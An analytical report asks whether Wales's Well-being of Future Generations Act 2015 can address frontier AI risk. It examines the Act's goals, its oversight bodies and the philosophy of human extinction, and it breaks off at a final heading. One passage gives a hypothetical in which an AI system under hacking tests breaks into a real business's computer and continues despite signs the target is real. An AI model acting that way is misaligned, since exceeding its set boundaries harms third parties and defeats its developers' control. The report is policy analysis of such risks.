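# Whether sustainability-based laws such as the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act can reach AI risk

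## What does the Welsh Act require, and who must obey it?

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* ("the Act") is a law of the National Assembly for Wales, the devolved legislature now called the Senedd, or Welsh Parliament. It obliges Welsh public authorities, from the Welsh Government down to councils and health boards, to improve the well-being of Wales without damaging the prospects of later generations. It also created an independent Future Generations Commissioner for Wales ("the Commissioner") to guard those generations' interests. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2015, and most of it came into force on 1 April 2016. Its promoters were mainly concerned with climate change and the overuse of natural resources. A decade later, the question is whether a law of this type also gives anyone a basis for acting on dangers from advanced artificial intelligence.

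### Where the Act came from

Wales has had a sustainable development duty for as long as it has had a devolved legislature. Section 121 of the *Government of Wales Act 1998*, the UK statute that set up the Assembly, required the Assembly to make a scheme for promoting sustainable development, consult on it, report on it every year and assess its effectiveness once every electoral cycle. The duty applied only to the Assembly, not to councils or health boards.

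A decade of schemes and reports changed little. *Taking the long view* (2020), a history of the Act's development, draws on interviews with ten people involved, seven of whom brought up the 1998 duty. Peter Davies, the former Sustainable Futures Commissioner for Wales, recalled that every evaluation had "pointed to the weakness in the application of the duty". The Wales Audit Office reached much the same conclusion in 2010. That year, the UK Government also closed the UK-wide Sustainable Development Commission, which Wales had relied on to meet part of its obligations.

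Climate change was the main motive for something stronger. Jane Davidson, then the Welsh environment minister, told the interviewers about "absolutely terrifying climate change data" from the scientist Kevin Anderson. Interviewees also remembered a report in which the conservation charity WWF calculated that humanity would need three planets if everyone consumed as people in Wales did. The sample was small, as only ten of the 25 people approached took part, but the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, in *Our timeline to well-being*, also traces Davidson's proposal to WWF's 2007 work. The measure began as the Sustainable Development Bill. The Welsh Government changed the name to include "well-being" in 2012, partly because a senior official thought the older phrase had negative associations.

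The Act's core wording predates Welsh devolution and comes from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the UN's World Commission on Environment and Development. It is widely known as the Brundtland report, after the commission's chair, Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It tied the idea to limits on environmental resources and on what the biosphere can absorb. It also warned that new technology "entails high risks", but its examples were new forms of pollution and new forms of life.

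### What the Act requires

Section 3 contains the central duty: "Each public body must carry out sustainable development." Section 2 defines sustainable development as a process of improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales. In practice, a public body must set and publish "well-being objectives" designed to maximise its contribution to each of seven national goals, and then take all reasonable steps to meet them.

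Section 4 of the Act lists seven goals, each with a short description. They are a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and "globally responsible", with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives.

Later legislation can change the descriptions of the goals. In April 2024, a new statute on social partnership replaced "decent work" with "fair work" in the text of the first goal (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025).

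Section 5 sets out the sustainable development principle, which requires a public body to act in a way that "seeks to ensure" that people's present needs are met "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Apart from the words "seeks to ensure", this is the Brundtland formula almost unchanged. Because a body has to seek this result rather than achieve it, the principle governs its conduct and does not guarantee an outcome.

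To act this way, a body must take account of five things, which Welsh officials call the five ways of working. Long term means balancing short-term needs against the need to safeguard the ability to meet long-term ones. Prevention means considering how using money and staff now could stop problems from occurring or getting worse. Integration means considering how each of the body's objectives affects the seven goals, its other objectives and the objectives of other public bodies. Collaboration means considering how working with others, or across its own departments, could help. Involvement means bringing in people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the population the body serves.

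Stokes and Smyth (2024) report in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?* that no court had yet enforced the Act, and that three High Court judges in two cases had thought judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a public authority's decision, unsuitable for enforcing it. One of the judges, Mrs Justice Lambert, described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". Stokes and Smyth think this too sweeping. They see the duty to publish objectives as an ordinary hard-edged one, since a body either published them or did not. The duty to take account of the five ways of working resembles duties that courts routinely enforce. Even so, a court would normally let the body decide how much weight to give each consideration. On this reading, a council that never thought about the long term at all might be acting unlawfully, while one that thought about it only briefly would usually be legally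 safe.

### Who must obey, and who checks

The duty binds only the "public bodies" listed in section 6. The list began with the Welsh Ministers, local authorities, health boards, national park and fire authorities, the environmental regulator and a few cultural and funding bodies. By 2023 it covered 48 organisations. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Senedd, reports that the Welsh Government added eight more in 2024 and that one left the list in March 2026 when the government absorbed it. That leaves 55, which matches the figure in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Later additions include Transport for Wales, the Welsh Revenue Authority and Digital Health and Care Wales. The list contains no UK Government department and no company that develops AI.

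The Act also set up local partnerships called public services boards, in which councils, health boards, fire authorities and the environmental regulator draw up a joint well-being plan for their area.

Two office-holders oversee the public bodies. Section 18 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives one of them, the Commissioner, a general duty to promote the sustainable development principle. In particular, the Commissioner must act as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs" and encourage public bodies to take greater account of the long-term impact of what they do. For that purpose, the Commissioner monitors how far bodies are meeting their objectives, and may review a body and make recommendations to it. The term is seven years. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker has served since 1 March 2023.

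The other is the Auditor General for Wales, the head of public audit. Section 15 requires the Auditor General to examine every public body at least once in each electoral cycle, assess how far it followed the principle in setting its objectives and taking steps to meet them, and report the results to the Senedd. The latest report, *No time to lose*, was published in April 2025, ten years after the Act passed. In its summary, Audit Wales, the Auditor General's organisation, described good examples alongside cases in which public bodies had given the Act "little or no explicit consideration".

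### One council's objective, from draft to report

The experience of Swansea's city council shows how the Act works in ordinary administration. In 2022 and early 2023, the council was replacing its corporate plan along with its well-being objectives. One of the new objectives was to deliver on nature recovery and climate change. Audit Wales's *Setting of well-being objectives* (2023) traces how the council chose its objectives.

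Officers first gathered evidence from the council's annual report and risk register, the local public services board's assessment of well-being, the Commissioner's 2020 report and the Welsh Government's Future Trends Report, a forecast that the Act requires ministers to publish after each Senedd election. For five of the six objectives, including the climate one, they wrote a paper explaining why the subject should be an objective and carried out a detailed impact assessment. They then consulted residents. Few replied, and the respondents did not represent the full diversity of the population, so the council also used earlier exercises, including a 2021 climate survey.

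Swansea council adopted the plan, with six objectives, on 30 March 2023. The plan included the statement that section 7 requires, explaining why the objectives would contribute to the goals and how the council would pursue, fund and review them. The council had set its own rule that the plan could include only steps that already had funding. Departments then had to show in their service plans how their priorities supported the objectives and what measures they would use.

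In July 2023 the auditors concluded that Swansea had applied the sustainable development principle, and cited its climate objective as a good example of balancing short-term and longer-term needs. They also wanted better engagement with residents and more measures of outcomes. One of the plan's existing measures was to report regularly on successful collaboration with partners such as the signatories of a local climate charter. On 3 July 2025 the council approved its *Annual Review of Performance 2024-25* (2025), which served as both its annual well-being report under the Act and a self-assessment under a separate local government law. Other councils also combine the two, as Torfaen Council does in its *Annual Self-Assessment and Well-Being Report*.

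Most of this is planning, and a competent council would do much of it anyway. The Act adds an obligation to show the reasoning in public against a fixed set of goals, but the council still chose the objectives. A danger is unlikely to become an objective if it appears in none of the documents the council's officers consult, and the auditors look mainly at how well the body reasoned from the evidence it had. The contents of those documents therefore matter. For the Future Trends Report, section 11 requires ministers to take into account UN action on the Sustainable Development Goals and the UK's assessment of risks from climate change. Ministers may add other material, but no comparable provision directs them to consider risks from technology.

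### Frontier AI and AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Unlike software made for one job, such as reading X-rays, a single frontier system can draft a letter, write a computer program and operate other software on a user's behalf for hours. A system that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

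AI risk here means severe and widespread harm from frontier AI. Somebody could misuse a system to mount cyberattacks or develop a weapon. Humans could lose control of a system that pursues its task in ways they did not intend and cannot stop. A company, a government or a small group could also use such systems to gather power that nobody else can check. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of AI risk involves lesser harms that would still be very bad.

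In a hypothetical example of how loss of control could occur on a small scale, a company tests a new AI system's hacking skills in what it believes is a sealed simulation, but has mistakenly left the test machine connected to the internet. The system has been told to break into a computer. It breaks into one that belongs to a real business and continues despite signs that the target is real. Nobody intended this, and the damage might be slight, but a capable system would have crossed a boundary that its makers believed they had set.

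AI also has everyday effects, which are separate from AI risk. An employer may replace clerical staff with software, a health board may buy a tool for sorting referrals that serves some patients worse than others, or a council may move a service online and cut off residents who lack a good connection or the necessary skills. These are real harms, and some will fall on future generations. But Welsh public bodies know a good deal about them and control many of the means of reducing them, such as procurement, training and the design of their own services. Reducing AI risk instead requires testing powerful systems before release, securing them against theft, and deciding whether and how fast companies may build stronger ones.

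AI risk is not always easy to separate from other questions about AI. A planning authority considers the land, electricity and water needed for a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI, whatever the systems inside may be capable of. The distinction is still necessary, because a public office could publish a great deal about AI and jobs without addressing AI risk at all.

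### Three tests

Whether the Act can reach AI risk depends on three things, and an answer on one of them settles little about the others.

The Act covers AI risk if its goals and sustainable development principle, fairly read, include severe harm from frontier AI. A public body or the Commissioner could then cite the Act as a reason to address that harm.

In this report, the Act reaches AI risk if anyone with duties or functions under it can affect the conduct of the companies that build frontier AI, or of the governments that regulate them. Broad wording is not enough, because it can cover risks that no one with those duties or functions can affect. For example, a large asteroid strike would certainly compromise the ability of future generations to meet their needs, but Welsh councils have no power to prevent one.

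The remaining test, attention and expertise, is whether the Commissioner's office has taken up AI risk, as distinct from AI in jobs and services, and has staff or advisers who can judge technical claims about frontier systems. An office can leave part of a wide mandate unused. It can also speak about matters on which it has no power to compel anyone, and sometimes influence people by doing so.

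## Do the well-being goals cover harm from advanced AI?

Because a public body designs its objectives around the well-being goals, a danger that fits none of them has no obvious place in its plans. In section 4, the National Assembly for Wales gave each of the seven goals a short description, and none mentions artificial intelligence, computers or any other specific technology. This doesn't necessarily exclude AI, because courts often apply general words to things the legislature didn't have in mind. Whether a goal covers harm from AI depends on how broad its wording is, which varies a good deal from goal to goal.

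### Two readings of "A resilient Wales"

The Act describes a resilient nation mostly in terms of nature, whereas most people would call a country resilient if it could recover from a serious shock, such as a flood or a cyberattack. The Act's resilient nation "maintains and enhances" a biodiverse environment in which healthy ecosystems "support social, economic and ecological resilience and the capacity to adapt to change". A note in brackets then gives climate change as an example, introduced by the words "for example". It is unclear which part of the sentence the final phrase, about adapting to change, belongs to.

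On the narrow reading, the ecosystems support both resilience and the capacity to adapt, so the goal covers only resilience that comes from nature. Examples would include wetlands that hold back floodwater and soils that keep farms productive through a drought. Healthy ecosystems would not help a country whose payment systems had failed, so on this reading the goal has no bearing on AI risk, although it would apply to a data centre that damaged a river.

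On the broad reading, the nation maintains and enhances two separate things, its natural environment and its capacity to adapt to change. The words "for example" show that climate change is only one kind of change, and the arrival of AI systems that can break into most computers would be another.

A council's emergency planners might propose an objective of keeping essential services running for two weeks after an AI-assisted attack disables the council's computers. They could justify it under this goal only on the broad reading, and would otherwise need a different goal.

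The grammar favours the narrow reading, because English readers normally attach a phrase to the nearest words it fits, and "support" is nearer than "maintains and enhances". The Act's Welsh text, *Deddf Llesiant Cenedlaethau’r Dyfodol (Cymru) 2015*, has equal legal standing and begins the closing phrase with "ynghyd â", meaning "together with". This separates the phrase slightly more than "and" does, but the phrase still comes straight after the reference to ecosystems, so the Welsh is ambiguous too.

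The drafting history supports the same reading as the grammar. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Bill* (2015) reproduces the goals as they stood when the Bill entered the Assembly on 7 July 2014. The original description of a resilient Wales began with "A biodiverse natural environment" and mentioned neither a nation nor climate change. In February 2015 a Welsh Government amendment recast it as a nation that "uses natural resources in a way and at a rate" that maintains such an environment, and added the reference to climate change. The enacted text omits the words about natural resources. This arguably loosened the link to nature, but the ecosystems stayed in the middle of the sentence.

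Some of the surrounding material supports the broad reading. In its memorandum, the Welsh Government wrote that long-term thinking "closely aligns with the resilience well-being goal", because predicting the challenges Wales may face helps people, organisations and businesses to prepare. Here resilience means general preparedness, with no reference to ecosystems. In a Welsh-language guide for young people, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2017) also described a resilient Wales as one that is ready for events such as floods. The simplified guide has no legal authority, and floods are a natural hazard, but being ready for events is broader than having healthy ecosystems.

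The Welsh Government's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) add that every goal has economic, social, environmental and cultural aspects. This is some evidence against reading a goal as purely ecological. A defender of that narrow reading could answer that ecosystems have economic and social benefits, and that the sentence refers to those benefits.

A lawyer might also argue from the structure of the Act. Sections 2 and 5 define terms with the word "means", whereas section 4 provides only that the goals are "listed and described". A description can be less restrictive than a definition, so perhaps the goal is simply a resilient Wales, and the sentence beside it illustrates the idea. But the descriptions supply nearly all of the goals' content, so anyone free to disregard them could fit almost any policy under a title such as "A prosperous Wales".

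The narrow reading fits the sentence better. The broad reading is still defensible, because the Government that promoted the Bill described the goal in similar terms. A public body that openly adopted the broad reading would probably be taking only a small legal risk.

### Health and safety

Other goals cover some AI harms much more easily. The description of "A healthier Wales" has two parts. One is about people understanding the choices and behaviours that will benefit their future health, which matches the problems the Government listed in its memorandum, such as obesity, diabetes and lack of exercise. The other describes a society in which "people's physical and mental well-being is maximised", and it doesn't limit which causes of harm count. If somebody used an AI system to help make a pathogen and then released it, the resulting illness and death would clearly be a failure to meet this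 goal. The same is true if an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital and patients died.

However, this covers the harm only through its effect on people and leaves out the AI system itself. A health board could plan well for a pandemic without considering whether AI had made one more likely. The goal gives a strong reason to prepare for the consequences of misuse, but a weaker one to take an interest in how companies build and test frontier AI.

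The Act describes the goal "A Wales of cohesive communities" as "Attractive, viable, safe and well-connected communities." This description does not limit the source of danger. A town that lost its water supply because hackers had disabled the treatment works would not be safe or viable.

Lawyers also read a word in light of the words around it, and "attractive" and "well-connected" suggest streets, housing and transport. In the memorandum, the Welsh Government listed "safe communities free of crime and violence" as an influence on health, alongside green spaces and the condition of local neighbourhoods. If safety includes freedom from crime, it easily covers most misuse of AI, because using AI to defraud residents or sabotage a power supply is a crime even if the person responsible is abroad.

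Loss of human control is harder to fit under this goal. An AI system could act against its developers' wishes without anyone intending a crime, and the danger might not appear in any particular community until very late. The single word "safe" in a list about good places to live is weak support for treating loss of control as part of this goal's subject, even though a worldwide loss of control would make every Welsh community unsafe.

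### Wealth, power and culture

"A prosperous Wales" has the longest description, and about half of it is environmental. It describes a low-carbon society that recognises the limits of the global environment, uses resources efficiently and acts on climate change. The rest is about a skilled and educated population in an economy that generates wealth and jobs and lets people share in that wealth "through securing fair work". Mass unemployment caused by AI would clearly fall under this goal, as would the electricity consumption of data centres.

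The words about fair work may cover more than their drafters expected. Work is the only means of sharing wealth that the description mentions. If a few companies' AI systems came to do most of the valuable work, the economy could generate enormous wealth and still fail the goal, because few people would earn any of it through work. This provides some basis for applying the Act to concentrated economic power.

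A minister who wanted to attract AI companies could cite the same goal as easily as one who wanted to restrain them, because its first adjective is "innovative". In the memorandum, the Welsh Government discussed innovation as one of the long-term challenges facing Wales and warned that a lack of it might lower living standards.

The goal "A more equal Wales" describes a society that enables people to fulfil their potential whatever their background or circumstances, including socio-economic ones. A medical tool that worked worse for some groups of patients would clearly conflict with this goal. The goal arguably also covers concentration of power. In its evidence for the goals, the Government observed that "advantage, power and resources are not distributed evenly", and that people differ in their ability to make their views heard, but it was concerned with disadvantaged groups within Wales.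 A company or government that used AI to escape every check on its conduct is a different problem, and no goal mentions democracy, elections or accountable government.

The culture goal describes a society that promotes and protects culture, heritage and the Welsh language, and encourages people to take part in the arts, sport and recreation. It is relevant to AI tools that work badly in Welsh, but it has little to do with AI risk, except that a large enough disaster would also damage culture.

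### Global responsibility

The goal "A globally responsible Wales" might seem to cover dangers that cross borders. The Welsh Government added it to the original Bill through its amendments of February 2015. It describes a nation that, when doing anything to improve its own well-being, takes account of whether the action "may make a positive contribution to global well-being".

That wording limits the goal in three ways. The goal applies only when a body is already acting for the benefit of Wales, so reducing global dangers is not an aim in its own right. The nation then only has to consider whether the action might benefit the world, and the wording does not mention possible harm.

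If Welsh ministers were deciding whether to support a data centre where a company would train frontier AI, the goal would apply because they would be acting to improve the Welsh economy. On a literal reading, they could satisfy it just by recording that the systems might contribute to global well-being by speeding up medical research.

A sensible reply is that nobody can judge whether a contribution is positive without also looking at the damage. The statutory guidance offers some support for this. The Welsh Government's *Shared Purpose* (2016) acknowledges that what happens in Wales "can have positive and adverse impacts outside of Wales", but then suggests that public bodies might focus on decarbonisation and on sustainable consumption and production. The second area includes buying goods and services. A body buying an AI product could perhaps treat the developer's safety record as part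 of the purchase's global impact, although the guidance's examples are waste, food and natural resources.

### The principle is wider than the goals

The sustainable development principle in section 5 has no environmental wording, and no definition confines "needs" to natural resources. An AI catastrophe that wrecked the economy or left people unable to govern themselves would compromise future generations' ability to meet their needs at least as surely as mismanaging forests would. The principle's wording therefore plainly extends to AI risk, though whether it covers a catastrophe that leaves no later generations is a separate problem.

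However, the Welsh Government's guidance presents the goals as the "what" of the Act and the principle as the "how". The principle shapes how a body does the work it has taken on, but does not by itself add a new subject to that work.

The prevention limb covers "problems" of any kind, but only where preventing them helps to meet the well-being objectives of the body itself or of another body, so the goals still limit its reach. A health board with an objective on infectious disease could use this limb to justify work on AI-assisted biological threats, while a museum with objectives on access and heritage would struggle to do so.

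In the memorandum, the Government gave an explanation narrower than the Act's wording. It described preventative action as a way to stop the long-term challenges it had considered when developing the goals: poverty, innovation, skills, ecosystems, climate change, health, inequality, and culture and language. The list did not include harm from a new technology.

Integration, collaboration and involvement also depend on the goals or on objectives set under them. The long-term limb is the exception because it mentions neither. The drafters of the National Assembly for Wales Act gave it particular weight where meeting short-term needs "may have detrimental long term effect". That fits the data centre example well, because the jobs would come soon and any contribution to AI risk would come later. The principle is therefore most useful when a public body is itself doing something that might add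 to the danger, and much less useful for a body with no connection to frontier AI.

The Commissioner's general duty as a guardian of future generations is also not tied to the well-being goals. On the wording alone, the Commissioner could treat AI risk as part of the office's remit without first fitting it under the goal of a resilient Wales or a healthier Wales.

### Environmental signs elsewhere in the Act

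When part of a statute is ambiguous, lawyers look at the rest of it for signs of what the legislature intended. Several of the signs in this Act concern the environment.

Section 11 requires ministers to consult two sources for the Future Trends Report, one on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and one on climate risk. The Welsh Government's explanatory notes on the section add no others. The UK also keeps a general register of national risks, which includes cyberattacks and pandemics, but section 11 does not require ministers to consult it. Someone arguing for a narrow reading could fairly point out that climate change is the only risk for which the Act requires ministers to consult a risk assessment.

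The UN goals are a less helpful example for that side. Section 11 originally referred to a draft of them. *Minor and Consequential Amendments and Repeals*, a schedule to the Environment (Wales) Act 2016, replaced the draft with the version the UN adopted in September 2015. According to the statutory guidance, that version contains 17 goals and 169 targets, which concern people, prosperity and peace as well as the planet.

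A bigger obstacle for AI risk is that the trends report must contain "predictions of likely future trends" in well-being. Automation of office work is a trend, and ministers could hardly leave it out if they expected it to change Welsh incomes. A loss of control over a frontier system would be a sudden event, and officials might well consider it unlikely. The Government had said in the memorandum that the report would assess "uncertainties" as well as trends, which would have suited AI risk better, but section 11 does not use that word.

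Section 19 allows the Commissioner to advise public bodies, with a note in brackets that this "includes providing advice on climate change". The mention of climate change shows the drafters' main worry, but the word "includes" means the Commissioner can advise on other subjects too.

The memorandum and a later law give mixed evidence on the goals' scope. One of the Government's criteria was that the goals together should produce a sustainable Wales that "respects environmental limits". To show that the Assembly had the power to pass the Bill, the Government relied on 19 devolved subjects, from agriculture to the Welsh language, and the only modern technology named was genetically modified organisms. More recently, Senedd Cymru's *Environment (Principles, Governance and Biodiversity Targets) (Wales) Bill* placed the sustainable development formula and the seven goals inside a new "environmental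 objective". Yet it listed ecosystem resilience and climate change adaptation separately, which would be odd if the goals were only about those things.

All this is evidence of what the Act's drafters cared about. It carries most weight where the wording is ambiguous, as in the resilience goal, and much less against plain words such as "safe" or "physical and mental well-being".

### How much freedom public bodies have

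The Act requires public bodies to take the statutory guidance into account, and the Welsh Government wrote the 2016 edition broadly. The guidance calls the goals "indivisible" and an "integrated set of seven". It also leaves each body to work out its own part: "The Act does not define what contribution you should make." It suggests looking at all the goals through a single challenge, such as poverty, health inequalities or climate change. AI could be another. The guidance also advises bodies to use the goals when considering short-, medium- and long-term risks, and to look at least ten years ahead and preferably 25. The Government updated the guidance in July 2024, according to the law firm Blake Morgan's summary, *Statutory guidance on the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*.

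Even if the goals form one set, they do not necessarily cover loss of control over AI just because it could destroy prosperity, health, safety and culture together. A nuclear war could do that too. Goals that covered every catastrophe because of its consequences would not help a council decide which ones to work on. The Government had wanted to keep the goals few so that they would not become a "wish list" of policy issues.

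Legal scholars have not settled how far the goals extend. Stokes and Smyth, who do not discuss AI, expect many questions of interpretation to be resolved only as the Act "beds in", such as what would follow if a public body met some goals but not others. They also think that aspirations such as a resilient or healthier Wales could later become a source of legal norms, even if they were not one when the Act passed. A broad reading of the goals could therefore gain acceptance through use, particularly if public bodies adopted it and nobody objected.

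The well-being goals currently allow a public body to address AI risk but do not require it to. A council could defend an objective on AI-driven disruption under the goals on health and safe communities, and with more difficulty under the goal on resilience. It would be hard to fault a council that never mentioned AI risk, because no goal singles it out and councils choose their own objectives.

Making the obligation explicit would mean changing the goals. The Bill as introduced would have let ministers change them by regulations, after consultation. Section 4 as enacted doesn't give ministers that power, and when "fair work" was substituted into the goals in 2024, it was done through an Act of the Senedd. The Commissioner can, however, recommend changes to the goals when advising ministers.

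The table below applies this reading to seven kinds of harm. The first four are forms of AI risk, and the others are everyday or local effects of AI. "Clear" means the harm falls within the ordinary meaning of the goal's description, "arguable" means it fits only on a broad reading, and "absent" means the description offers no real support for including it.

| Harm | Prosperous | Resilient | Healthier | More equal | Cohesive communities | Culture and language | Globally responsible |
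|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak caused with AI help | Absent | Arguable | Clear | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Arguable |
| AI-assisted attack on hospitals or water supplies | Arguable | Arguable | Clear | Absent | Clear | Absent | Arguable |
| Loss of human control over an AI system | Absent | Arguable | Arguable | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Arguable |
| Concentration of power through AI | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Arguable |
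| Mass unemployment | Clear | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Absent | Absent |
| Health tools that serve some patients or Welsh speakers worse | Absent | Absent | Clear | Clear | Absent | Clear | Absent |
| Carbon emissions and damage to nature from data centres | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Clear |

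## Does a duty to protect future people's needs cover human extinction?

Under the sustainable development principle, a public body should not compromise the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. If humanity died out, there would be no future generations whose ability could be compromised, so the duty, read literally, does not rule out extinction. Hardly anyone thinks this makes extinction acceptable. Either the duty covers more than its wording suggests, or another principle is needed to supplement it.

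The Brundtland formula itself raises the problem of responsibility towards people who do not yet exist. *The Philosophical Bottleneck of the Sustainable Development Ideal* places this responsibility at the philosophical core of sustainable development. Sceptics ask how such people can have rights and how anyone could know their needs. Extinction is an even harder case because these people would never exist.

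### Ten imperfect generations

A hypothetical country has 3 million people, about as many as Wales, and all of them have what they need. If it survives, ten more generations of 3 million people will live there, and 95% of each generation will have their needs met. That is 28.5 million people with enough and 1.5 million without. If instead everyone now alive lives out a comfortable life but nobody has children, the country will be empty within about a century, and the number of future people with unmet needs will be zero.

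A rule that minimises the number of people with unmet needs ranks an empty country above one where anyone goes short. Even if only one person went short in each of ten generations, the total would be ten, compared with zero in the empty country. A rule that maximises the number of people with enough would rank survival higher. But it would also rank generations of 6 million, with half of them in want, above smaller generations in which 2.85 million people have enough, because 3 million people in the larger generations would have enough.

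The example comes from an old objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering. In 1958 R. N. Smart argued that anyone who took the theory seriously would have to regard a "benevolent world-exploder" who killed everyone painlessly as a saviour. Knutsson traces the argument to Ingemar Hedenius, who made it in Swedish in 1955.

The Act does not require anyone to minimise unmet needs, but the example shows that concern about unmet needs alone gives no reason to prevent extinction. Philosophers do defend rules that put deprivation first. *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation* proposes that freeing one generation from deprivation should always outweigh making another affluent. That is a plausible way to share resources between generations that will exist, but it does not address whether there should be more generations.

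### The people who would die

The obvious reply is that extinction would kill people now alive, and section 5 also protects the needs of the present. If an AI system killed everyone next year, that would be contrary to this part of the duty, even if the part about future people did not cover extinction.

This reply also works for later dates. The victims of a catastrophe in 2150 would be a future generation, and they would exist, so the catastrophe would destroy their ability to meet their needs. Every violent extinction has a last generation of victims, so the reply leaves out only the people who would have lived after them.

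Counting the victims in the example reverses the result at first, since 3 million deaths outnumber 1.5 million people in want. But if 5% of each generation is in want, their total exceeds the deaths after 20 generations, or roughly 500 to 600 years. If one death counts as much as ten people in want, this takes 200 generations. Giving deaths more weight delays the point at which they are outweighed but never removes it, provided the country lasts long enough and some of its people are always in want.

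Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Torres holds what the paper calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. Suppose a disaster killed 99% of 8 billion people. On this view, killing the remaining 80 million would be terrible, but no worse than any other 80 million deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought instead that the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater than the difference between peace and 99%, because only killing the last 1% would destroy everything that could have come later.

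In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen explains why deaths alone do not seem to account for what is so terrible about extinction. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will outlive them.

The reply about deaths suits person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Jan Narveson, who held such a view, concluded that there would be nothing bad about everyone freely choosing to have no children, and that humanity has no obligation to continue. Someone who agrees will think the duty to present and future victims covers everything that matters, but someone troubled by the peacefully emptied country will think it leaves something out.

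Extinction might also harm the last people, who would know that nobody will follow them. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) points out that medical researchers and political activists often work towards goals they will not live to see. Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. If present needs include having successors, even a painless end through infertility would breach the duty.

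Extending a duty to protect future people's needs to cover human extinction stretches the word "needs" a long way. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, take the basic needs of human life to be roughly food, clothing and shelter. The Welsh Act gives the wider meaning some support, because it counts cultural well-being as part of sustainable development, and a language or a choir needs new people to keep it going.

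### People who are never born

Another natural answer is that whatever prevents a generation from existing destroys its abilities along with everything else about it. Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* quotes Jonathan Schell, who wrote that a nuclear holocaust would bring, besides everyone's death, "a separate, distinct loss", the cancellation of all future generations.

It is hard to identify anyone who suffers this loss, because a person who is never conceived has no abilities to lose. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. Similarly, anyone who makes a promise should keep it, but nobody has a duty to make promises in order to keep them. Frick's theory supports the common intuition, known as the asymmetry, that there is a reason not to create miserable people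 but no corresponding reason to create happy ones. The Brundtland formula fits this pattern, since it rules out leaving a generation unable to meet its needs but does not require that future generations exist.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on Parfit's last work to defend the claims of possible people. Parfit argued that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Under his wide person-affecting principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. Beard and Kaczmarek infer that choosing extinction could fail to take account of the interests people would have had if they had lived and been glad of it. Their opponent Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks nobody can bear the burden of never existing, but they reply that interests include receiving benefits as well as avoiding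 burdens.

If possible people have claims, however, a great many people have them, including those who are never born because a health board provides contraception. It would be absurd to accuse the board of compromising their ability to meet their needs. Finneron-Burns raised a similar objection, that even ordinary daily activities would become wrong because they affect who is born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a possible person's claim to exist need not be equivalent to a living person's claim to help. A lawyer could add that section 5 protects "generations", not individuals, and that contraception changes who is in the next generation but does not prevent there being one, as extinction would.

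The total view ranks populations by the total well-being in them, as the survey *Population Ethics* explains, so the loss of future lives counts even if it has no victim. In the example, the ten imperfect generations rank higher, provided that their lives contain more good than bad overall.

The total view, though, goes too far as a reading of the Act. Torres reports estimates by the view's sympathisers that the universe could hold at least 10^58 future people, most of them living in computer simulations. Compared with the needs of that many people, the needs of everyone in Wales today would count for almost nothing. But the Act mentions present needs first and asks public bodies to balance them with future needs.

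Philosophers who agree that extinction would be the worst outcome do not agree on why. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) finds three points in Jeff McMahan's explanation unassailable, but thinks the explanation depends on a fourth that McMahan has not established.

### Whether the duty assumes that people will continue

A lawyer might prefer to avoid population ethics and argue from the purpose of the duty. The formula refers to future generations as people who will exist, and a legislature that required public bodies to protect their ability to meet their needs surely assumed that they would. On this argument, a public body that helped to end humanity would defeat the duty's purpose, even if no one was left alive.

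But a law can assume something without requiring anyone to bring it about. Pensions law assumes that some people will reach pension age, but it doesn't require the pensions office to keep them alive until then. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that the duty also protects humanity's continued existence.

Either of two philosophical positions would explain why a law for future generations should cover whether those generations exist, without giving each possible person a claim. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, proposes that humanity itself has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain humanity rather than to maximise the number of happy lives. He can therefore deny a duty to create happy people without being indifferent to extinction. Hans Jonas, whom Torres also discusses, held that human beings are the only creatures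 known to be capable of moral responsibility, and derived from this a direct duty not to destroy the future possibility of human life.

The formula's history also supports reading the duty to cover extinction. The Brundtland commission considered nuclear war the gravest danger to the environment, so its members did not think sustainable development was compatible with the end of humanity. A court asked to interpret section 5 in light of its purpose would probably find this more persuasive than any theory of population, though it would be evidence that the commission assumed humanity would continue, not evidence of a specific duty to prevent extinction.

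### A sustainable state or a sustainable path

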